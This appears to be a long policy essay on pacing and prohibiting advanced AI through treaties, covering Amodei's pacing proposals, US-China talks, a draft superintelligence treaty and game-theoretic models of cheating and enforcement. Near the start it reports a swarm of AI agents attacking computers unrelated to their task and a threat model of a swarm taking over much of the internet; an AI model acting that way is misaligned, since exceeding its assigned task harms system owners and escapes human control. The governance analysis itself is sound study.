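A better answer for gradualists than the compliance record is that a working regime can change G and B, which the model keeps fixed for any given depth. Inspectors can detect cheating sooner. Industries can find substitutes that make the next restriction cheaper, as happened under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. A regime can then deepen safely as long as cheating becomes less attractive faster than the limits tighten. With AI, cheating may well become more attractive over time, because more capable systems offer more to whoever breaks the agreement.

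### Pacing the frontier

The most prominent step-by-step proposal for AI comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

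Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models, but he considered current models worth studying. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, above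 all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for that last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

The sequence starts with one company making an easy commitment that outsiders can check. Companies take on harder commitments only after others have joined. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the essay, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too.

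In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. One of the speed limits would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

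The AI Futures Project, an outside forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped training.

Waiting periods do somewhat more, because they apply to every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI might advance to superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

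These forecasts come from one group's model. A different account of how AI speeds up research would change them, but only a very different one would raise the figure from two or three days to a year.

A gradualist can reply that a first step is supposed to demand little and to show who will follow and whether anyone can check compliance. By that standard the results are mixed. OpenAI did follow on evaluators, but Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators an employee's full access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. The Chayeses would probably see a vague promise that needs clarifying, while Downs and his co-authors would notice that compliance weakened as soon as the promise began to demand something of the companies. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the training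 delay, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a heavy sacrifice.

Lifland would start with a large step instead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Small first steps have the weakness that they risk little, so they give a suspicious rival little evidence of commitment. A pause would be stronger evidence, but it would do more harm if the rival took advantage of it.

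How much the United States would give up by moving first depends on its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not copy and learn from American ones. On that estimate, an American slowdown would also slow China, and restrictions on American companies would use up part of the lead but not necessarily all of it. That supports moving first on a modest scale, but not moving alone for long. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead allows, and would therefore probably require an agreement with Beijing.

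### Talks between Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the slowdown within days of the September essay. His reason, quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, was that "whoever wins AI wins". In Downs's terms, he was claiming that G is enormous and that a violator would keep its gains for good. A leader who believes this has little reason to trust any agreement, shallow or deep. The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times also criticized the proposal, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global rule-making.

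Even so, the two governments had begun to talk. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, but they signed no formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. That broader usage could make it harder to draft a ban on superintelligence in the narrower sense.

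An incident channel is a managerial device, based on the assumption that some alarming events will be accidents and that governments can keep them from escalating if they can explain themselves quickly. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on the obvious case, in which AI agents break into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and neither government can easily prove that it did not order the attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the First AI Crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such a crisis. The channel will have limited use until the two governments decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

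Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI in Military Situations* (2026) also cites Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported that Xi had called more generally for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Both governments also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, and the dispute over American chip exports continued. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders the same day that the United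 States opposed global regulation of AI. He and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The military understanding is the most concrete result of the talks, and it takes the form of a red line. It also looks like a small extension of the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Gradualists expect agreements to grow this way. But the 2026 version is a spoken commitment that the two sides describe differently, and they have announced no means of checking it. It is also very shallow by Downs's measure, because neither military is likely to want machines deciding on major operations anyway.

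Deeper limits would require a kind of verification that neither government has. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improving AI is SALT, the American and Soviet talks that capped missile numbers in the 1970s. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering routine questions.

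### Slower towards the same place

Other prohibitionists share Miotti's objection that pacing leaves the destination unchanged. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing was to stop. After the second essay, he decided that he had been too generous and changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He reasoned that even if six more generations of models lay ahead once AI began improving itself, Anthropic's promise would mean a wait of only 14 days for each, or 84 days in all.

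This is a fair description of what Anthropic has done so far, but less so of what Amodei has proposed. His legislation would block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. If safety research stalled, such a rule would stop development until it resumed, which is close to what the October 2025 letter on superintelligence called for. The two sides would still disagree about who has to prove what and what should happen in the years before anyone knows the answer.

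Amodei rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has not explained why he believes companies can do this safely, or how Anthropic would find out it was wrong.

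## The case for a prohibition supported by graduated limits

Governments can forbid the worst outcome outright and also set lower limits, with inspections and proportionate penalties, so that other governments can detect problems while they still have time to act. Supporters of this design agree with Schelling that the last line should be simple, and with the gradualists that most breaches call for a milder response than ending the treaty.

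### Safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has this structure. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. A country with reactors and enrichment plants could keep that promise for years while collecting everything it needed to break it, so these members also accept safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits their civilian nuclear material and inspects the plants that hold it. The treaty leaves most of the details to separate agreements between each country and the agency.

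To build a bomb secretly, such a country would first have to divert material from a declared plant or run a hidden one, and inspectors look for both. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under a model protocol from 1997, inspectors can also search for material that a country has not declared.

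In the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency, acting on intelligence from member states, demanded a special inspection of undeclared plutonium production in North Korea. The country gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, rescinded the notice before it took effect, and left in 2003. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Safeguards had given other governments about 13 years' warning, but neither their diplomacy nor the United Nations sanctions that followed the test stopped the programme. Safeguards also give little warning about states that stay outside the treaty, as India, Pakistan and Israel did.

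### A layered treaty on superintelligence

Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, borrows heavily from the NPT. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The drafters concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

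Article I absolutely prohibits parties from developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means", or trying to. Parties must also prevent activities that materially advance towards it, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. And they must help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders, since a single success anywhere would defeat the treaty's purpose.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability that no inspector could safely test. Scher and colleagues therefore include a presumption in Article II that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in violation of the limits on training is aiming at superintelligence. Inspectors then need to establish only how much computing went into a system, whereas under the British bill a prosecutor might have to show that the system could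 defeat an army.

Article IV forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold for the pause in Sanders's bill. A lower ceiling of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models past the main ceiling and released many of them openly, so a treaty could no longer stop people from using them but might stop large modifications. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² would need no permission.

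A limit on hardware supports these thresholds. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone who stayed just under the chip limit could therefore train small models undetected, but would need two years to exceed the main ceiling.

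Every year, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so Article VIII restricts research too. It covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improvements to AI chips. Officials would class each restricted activity as either controlled, which would allow it under supervision, or prohibited, which would bar anyone from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The boundary would be hard to police because a better training method for a medical model may also work for any other model.

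The drafters say research bans are normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative here. They hoped to verify this ban partly by interviewing and tracking researchers, and they counted roughly 5,000 at the leading companies. That plan has become weaker as companies use AI for more of the research. Scher and colleagues foresaw that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, and that those controls would be more invasive.

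Article X provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. The host country must give access within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. But an executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Routine monitoring of declared facilities would continue regardless, so the veto would matter most at undeclared sites, where a government would be most likely to cheat. Both countries would also keep monitoring each other through their own intelligence services.

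A government that suspects a breach would first ask the accused for an explanation, due within five days. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII would also let any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. That party could use force only as a last resort, and would have to stop once the threat had gone. Even an air strike would therefore be meant to restore the restraint, whereas parties following a grim trigger would abandon it.

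These threats are more believable against a small country than against either leader of the coalition. The United States and China could each block council sanctions on themselves, and both have nuclear weapons. The main deterrent for each would be the prospect that the other would resume development.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. An appendix sketches one possible route, in which governments start with joint declarations, then set up secure channels between officials and make confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems, and only later agree to binding limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles an early step on that route. Scher and colleagues also warn against delay, because chips spread and more capable models are harder to supervise.

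### Two tiers for autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have been working on a layered agreement about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) described one draft's rules on human control as a "two-tier structure" that combines prohibitions with positive duties. Some weapons would be illegal, and armies could use the rest only under certain conditions.

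The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discussed a later draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). That draft prohibited, among other things, using weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. Armies would have to keep other autonomous weapons under human judgement and control, test them in realistic conditions, and ensure that the weapons identified targets predictably and reliably. The expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025) had also called for a review whenever changes to an existing weapon significantly affected how it chose targets. Such a review could identify a permitted weapon that was gradually becoming a prohibited one.

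The prohibition in this draft is much more complicated than "no gas", because two armies could easily disagree over whether an attacker could have anticipated a weapon's effects. The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would give soldiers a clearer line to recognise. It also wanted to limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed may be a lawful target for only an hour before it is carrying civilians again.

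Negotiators weakened the outer tier before they had agreed to draft a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the experts' final report in September. The final text kept restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the laws of war but no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The ICRC had argued that these requirements and the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects worked together. Without the requirements, an army has less evidence to judge whether a weapon falls under the ban.

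On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which these talks take place, agreed to start developing rules over the next two years. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons international law can prohibit and which it can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations had refused to allow the word "negotiate" in the mandate.

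About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, 2026). The experts may still recommend a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026), but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

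### Relaxing the limits and leaving the treaty

Before signing a treaty of this kind, a government will want to know when the limits would loosen and how it could leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for answers in earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of them sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions for ending mostly cover early withdrawal, and the terms vary widely. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, one member's notice would end the whole agreement two years later. Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons must give a year's notice and cannot leave while they are fighting a war.

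Finke imagines a cap on training compute that officials raise each time the world meets some condition. A condition may be inaccurate, so that the cap rises although the danger remains. It may also be hard to verify, take more control from governments than they will tolerate, or lack a successful precedent.

Rules for ending the cap often avoid one weakness by accepting another. Everyone can verify a fixed expiry date, but the date isn't tied to the level of risk, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments would have to accept its judgement over their own. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that stronger systems were safe, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose.

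Finke puts accuracy first and sovereignty second, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The paper recommends choosing the conditions for raising the cap later. The cap would hold for five years while a new organisation proposed them. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This favours any government that wants the cap gone, since it can reject every proposal and wait.

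The draft by Scher and colleagues has no expiry date, and either the United States or China can veto a change to its thresholds. A deadlock would therefore leave the thresholds unchanged, even though fixed thresholds allow more capable systems each year as algorithms improve.

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, which took around four months. If a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to train at the cap and started building a data centre for them, a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time the outsider was ready. If builders became faster, the notice period would have to shrink. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

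Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. They want to protect the countries that stay, whereas Finke wants to protect a member that might otherwise lose its lead. Four months' notice with the chips intact would reproduce the NPT's breakout gap, which lets a country leave with the means to build a weapon. But a government that has decided to race has little reason to disarm itself first. It may ignore the procedure, and the other countries would again have to rely on sanctions and force.

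### Bargaining over the outer limits

Every added layer of limits brings back numbers to argue about. The superintelligence draft has three compute thresholds, a chip limit and a yearly quota of inspections. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and mention eight chips as a possible alternative to 16, and a government could just as easily propose 24.

The drafters reply that numerical caps also prevent disputes, because parties can measure 10²⁴ operations more easily than they can agree on what "dangerous" means. A concession on an outer limit also does less damage than one on the prohibition itself. By the drafters' arithmetic, raising the chip limit from 16 to 24 would cut the time a hidden cluster needed to reach the main ceiling from two years to 16 months, and raising it to 160 would cut the time to about ten weeks. Negotiators could use such figures to judge how much warning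 time they would lose with each concession.

The objection that a second line gives everyone an excuse is harder to answer. When a country breaches an outer limit, others can tell themselves that it has not crossed the line that counts, as they could when Iran exceeded the limits of its 2015 nuclear deal without building a bomb. The presumption in Article II would remove that excuse, but it is too sweeping to be believable in small cases. Read literally, it could treat a university as trying to build superintelligence because it trained a model slightly above 10²² operations and did not report it. Officials would surely let the university off, and the next offender would cite the case.

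Supporters of graduated limits can accept that some breaches will go unpunished and still argue that the limits give other governments more time to respond. If a treaty bans only superintelligence, the first undeniable violation might be the finished system. Under the added limits, an undeclared chip cluster or an illegal training run would alert those governments earlier, while they could still stop the project.

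Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty would delay a defecting country less than it could. Because it leaves existing chips in use, a country that broke out of the treaty could start its own AI project at once. If members dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a new project might need a decade or more. The drafters preferred to keep the benefits of current AI and rely on inspectors, limits to chip production, and gathering the chips in a few places where other countries could watch and disable them. That choice depends on governments acting on a warning much faster than they did with North Korea. They would probably have to agree on most of the response in advance.

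## When a first defection pays, and what deters it

Whether a threat of punishment deters a government depends on more than its severity, as a worked example can show.

In a simple model of a treaty between two rivals, each state gets 3 per period if both hold back and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use the same payoffs in *Discounted Repeated Games*, part of their course on game theory. A period is the time a state can cheat before the other notices and reacts. Compared with mutual restraint, a state gains 2 in the period when it cheats and loses 2 in each later period when both arm.

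### How long a punishment has to last

Under grim trigger, a cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every period after that, while a state that complies gets 3 every time. If δ is the discount factor, complying is at least as good as cheating when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A government has no reason to cheat if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one.

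If the discount factor is 0.9, a less drastic punishment is enough. A state that cheats gains 2 and loses 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 from one period of mutual arming, so it still comes out slightly ahead. With two periods it loses 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42, which is enough to deter it, and both states can then return to restraint.

The milder threat deters cheating only when the temptation is modest. In the tariff model of Downs and his co-authors, cheating pays 5. Two periods of punishment would no longer deter it if that payoff rose above 6.42, whereas grim trigger (permanent punishment) would work until it rose above 21. Assuming that the parties never punish by mistake, a red-line treaty on something governments badly want therefore needs a harsher threat than a loose ceiling does.

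But harsh punishment cannot make up for slow detection. Suppose a state can arm in secret and collect 5 every period until its rival finds out. At a discount factor of 0.9, grim trigger deters the state if discovery takes six periods but not if it takes seven, because even endless punishment would then start too late to outweigh the gains. This favours verified treaties, whether their limits are categorical or numerical, over bans without inspectors.

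The calculation shows when restraint can last, but not whether rivals will achieve it. If each expects the other to arm, arming is rational for both, and they can keep arming indefinitely. The calculation also assumes that nobody knows which period will be the last. If a treaty has a fixed expiry date and no likely successor, a state has nothing to lose by cheating in the final period. Its rival can foresee this and has less reason to hold back in the period before.

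### False alarms and forgiveness

Monitoring sometimes raises an alarm when nobody has cheated. Suppose this happens in 5 per cent of periods. Under grim trigger, the first false alarm ends cooperation for good. That alarm comes after 20 periods on average, and more likely than not it comes by the fourteenth. If the punishment lasts only two periods, the rivals cooperate for an average of 20 periods between punishments, or about 91 per cent of the time.

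The economists Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, explained why the parties to an agreement should accept some undeserved punishments. They studied a cartel whose members keep prices high by limiting output. Each firm can see the market price but not the other firms' output, so it can't tell whether a fall in price means that someone has cheated or that customers are buying less. The firms agree that when the price drops below a set trigger, they will all abandon their quotas for a fixed time and then return to them.

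No firm in the model ever cheats, and they all know it. They still have to start a price war whenever the price falls below the trigger, because if they excused low prices as bad luck, each firm could overproduce and blame the market. Deterring cheating therefore requires occasional price wars. The firms could have fewer of them by setting a lower trigger price, but they would then be more likely to overlook any cheating that did occur.

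Green and Porter thought the American railways of the 1880s fitted their model well. The estimates they cite correspond roughly to one ten-week price war a year, so the railways cooperated about four-fifths of the time. The price wars may have held the cartel together, though an observer might have taken them as signs that it kept failing.

The cartel model counts against the managerial school's tendency to excuse most breaches as misunderstandings. How forgiving a treaty can be depends on how good its monitoring is, because a mild penalty deters only if inspectors catch most real violations. The table gives the figures for the running example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and false alarms in 5 per cent of periods.

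| Length of punishment | Chance of catching a violation needed to deter it | Cooperation despite false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One period | Cannot deter | None |
| Two periods | 68% | 91% of the time |
| Five periods | 37% | 80% of the time |
| Permanent (grim trigger) | 21% | Ends after 20 periods on average |

Limited punishments are clearly better where inspectors catch most violations, as they can with large missiles. Where inspectors catch perhaps one violation in four, as may be true of secret work on biological weapons, only a punishment close to grim trigger deters violations. But such a punishment would soon destroy the treaty unless false alarms were much rarer than 5 per cent. A categorical limit helps if it makes alarms easier to interpret, which depends on whether what it forbids has no lawful use.

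Governments in a treaty can ask for an explanation, send inspectors and suspend a single offender's rights, whereas the firms in the model could not tell who had cheated or punish one member alone. Investigating before punishing reduces undeserved punishments but gives a real cheat more time.

### Violations too small to answer

Inspectors may detect a violation that no government thinks worth punishing. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling joked that a child must have invented salami tactics, in which each step is too small to provoke a response. Told by his parents not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which does not quite count. If they allow this, he stands up, since no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades about, goes a little deeper and argues that it averages out. Soon his parents are calling to him not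 to swim out of sight.

Schelling thought governments have the same trouble because most commitments are unclear in borderline cases. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. An intruder can therefore test a commitment with a small trespass, which it can call an accident if it meets resistance and otherwise treat as a precedent. When violations differ only in degree, a violator can escalate through steps that are each too small to trigger the promised response.

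The political scientist Richard Maass built a formal model of this in *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study for the Texas National Security Review. One state takes a slice, and its rival either accepts the loss or retaliates. The rival accepts if

r > v × (i + x)

where r is the cost of retaliating, v is the chance that retaliation will reverse the loss, i is the harm done by the slice, and x is the further harm the rival expects if it does nothing.

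Suppose a rival loses 10 units by retaliating and 4 from each small defection, and retaliation always works. If it considers each defection separately, it compares 10 with 4 and does nothing. After five defections it has lost 20, twice the loss from retaliating.

The rival could instead treat the first slice as a sign of more to come. If it expects four more, it stands to lose 20 in total and should retaliate at once. By the fourth slice, only 8 remains to be saved, which is too little to justify retaliating. Retaliation must also be fairly likely to work. If it succeeded only half the time, even a predicted loss of 20 would barely justify it.

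States that use salami tactics therefore try to look as though they want nothing more. Maass describes how the United States took Florida from Spain piece by piece in the 1810s while its presidents blamed the incursions on renegades. In 1819 John Quincy Adams, then secretary of state, secured Florida in a treaty that also renounced any American claim to Texas. Six years later, as president, he told his envoy to Mexico to propose moving the border set by the treaty.

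The rival could also count harm cumulatively and respond once the total exceeded 10, which would happen at the third slice. This makes sense if the first two slices are reversible. A state that has deployed too many warheads can remove the excess, so cumulative counting suits limits on stockpiles. It works less well for bans on tests, because the knowledge gained from a test can't be taken back. If the earlier slices are permanent, retaliation at the third can prevent only the harm from that slice and any later ones.

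This counting would be unnecessary if the rival had a way to retaliate that did less harm to itself. If it lost 3 by retaliating instead of 10, it could respond to every slice of 4 as it came. Maass recommends developing a range of such penalties, along with defences that stop a slice from succeeding. By this reasoning, small violations are more likely under a treaty whose only sanction is termination, and a scale of modest penalties would discourage them.

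But penalties do not always deter an offender who expects them. Russia probably foresaw sanctions when it annexed Crimea in 2014, according to Maass, but it valued the peninsula highly and thought the annexation unlikely to be reversed. Russia's prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015.

Schelling suggested instead that a country that cannot respond to every small violation may benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, like someone who plants a few booby traps at random because they cannot afford a complete fence. If each slice gains the violator 4 but carries a one-in-four chance of a response that does it 20 in harm, the expected loss of 5 exceeds the gain. But a random response will sometimes punish a government that made an honest mistake. Schelling also observed that salami tactics can fail even without random responses,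 as the Soviet Union found in Cuba when it misjudged how much the United States would tolerate.

Categorical limits have an advantage here if the first violation differs in kind from anything the treaty permits. That difference is much of what Schelling wanted from an obvious stopping place. Numerical limits rely more on penalties that are easy to impose, or on a fixed total at which the parties have agreed to act. None of this shows how often small treaty violations grow. Maass chose both of his historical cases because they fitted the model, and both concern territory.

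### Exit cascades

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) explained how small differences between people can decide whether a riot spreads. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person will. He thought the same reasoning applied to strikes, migration and walking out of a boring lecture.

Suppose a treaty has ten parties, and each will leave once a certain number of others have left. These thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one party at each number. The party with a threshold of 0 leaves even if no other party does. That leads the party with a threshold of 1 to leave, then the party with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have left. If the second party's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first party would still leave, but no party would be willing to leave second, so the other nine would stay.

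The two memberships are almost equally committed, with average thresholds of 4.5 and 4.6. Granovetter concluded that inferring what individuals want from what their group does is hazardous. A treaty that survives one withdrawal may still collapse after another, and a treaty may collapse even though most of its members would have preferred to stay.

Such sharp differences may be less common outside the model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the result less sensitive to one person's threshold. In the second treaty, for example, any other party might leave after a change of government, which would bring departures to two and set off all the rest. Given enough time, the two treaties could easily end the same way.

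The rule for responding to a breach also affects the thresholds. If everyone's obligations lapse as soon as one party defects, every other party effectively has a threshold of 1. If the parties suspend the treaty only towards the offender, the rest remain protected from one another and have less reason to leave. Penalties in multilateral treaties of either kind should therefore target the offender, as long as its breach leaves the other members reasonably safe.

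That condition may not hold if the offender is a major power. The simple model treats all departures alike, but a government may stay after eight small states leave and withdraw as soon as its main rival does. Bans on weapons that most members never wanted are the least vulnerable to a cascade of departures, because those members gain little by leaving, no matter who leaves first.

### When the first to succeed wins for good

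Suppose now that a technology would let its first possessor dominate everyone else permanently. Winning is worth 100. Continued cooperation is worth 30, which is what 3 a period comes to at a discount factor of 0.9. An attempt that others stop in time leaves the state with −10. If p is the chance of their stopping it, the state has no reason to try when

(1 − p) × 100 + p × (−10) ≤ 30

so p must be at least 70/110, or about 64 per cent. The length of any later punishment has dropped out of the calculation, because nobody would be in a position to punish the winner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws the contrast with nuclear deterrence. A country that strikes first with nuclear weapons has to fear the missiles its enemy has left, whereas the winner of a race to human-level AI would face no comparable second strike.

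The economist Li Gan derives the same formula for a pause in AI development by two rival powers. With the payoffs in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a 32 per cent chance that the other side catches a secret project in time is enough to deter one. That may not make the pause safe, because a government that went ahead anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. In the running example it would succeed 36 per cent of the time, which is still too often if a single success is decisive.

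The chance of stopping a project depends on how long it takes to finish. If monitors are equally likely to discover it in any month, they need roughly an 8 per cent chance each month to have a 64 per cent chance over a year. If the project takes only six months, they need more than 15 per cent a month to have the same overall chance.

Gan argues that during an AI pause, the time a secret programme would need to catch up with the leader will shrink even if everyone complies, because the parties go on accumulating computing power. In his example, the country that is behind would need 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Deterrence then requires more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months it would cost the two governments more than the agreement was worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to about 32 months. The payoffs and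 costs are illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is a good argument against a treaty whose inspections stay the same while the stock of chips grows.

A government also has to be willing to carry out its response. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating responds by restarting its own AI development, and the threat to do so deters cheating only if the country would be better off restarting than continuing to wait. If a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, as in a forecast he uses, the leading country would rather wait, so its threat is not credible. It becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Governments that think a race is very likely to end in catastrophe therefore cannot rely on threatening to join one, and would need some way to stop the offending project.

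Sabotage is one possibility, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that it would probably slow AI development without halting it permanently. If a state loses 10 with each failure and can try again, the chance of stopping each attempt has to rise from 64 per cent to 87.5 per cent to deter it, even before allowing for other states that might try. Effective enforcement would have to remove the means of starting again, for example by taking away the offender's chips.

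The prize of 100 may be too high, because the winner might lose control of what it had built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a government accepts that figure and values a catastrophe at −100, an attempt that is not stopped is worth 70 on average, and a 50 per cent chance of stopping it is enough to deter the government. If the government values a catastrophe at −367 or worse, it has no reason to try even without monitoring.

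That result depends on the other side holding back too. *Strategic Preemption* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because it assumes that one country's restraint does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. A government that expects its rival to race faces the danger whatever it does, so a greater danger gives it no extra reason to wait. Roussel and colleagues allow for several outcomes. If governments fear a catastrophe enough, both countries pause. With somewhat less fear, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. A country with a clear lead may also pause while the one behind races to overtake it. If the two are nearly level and not afraid enough, both race.

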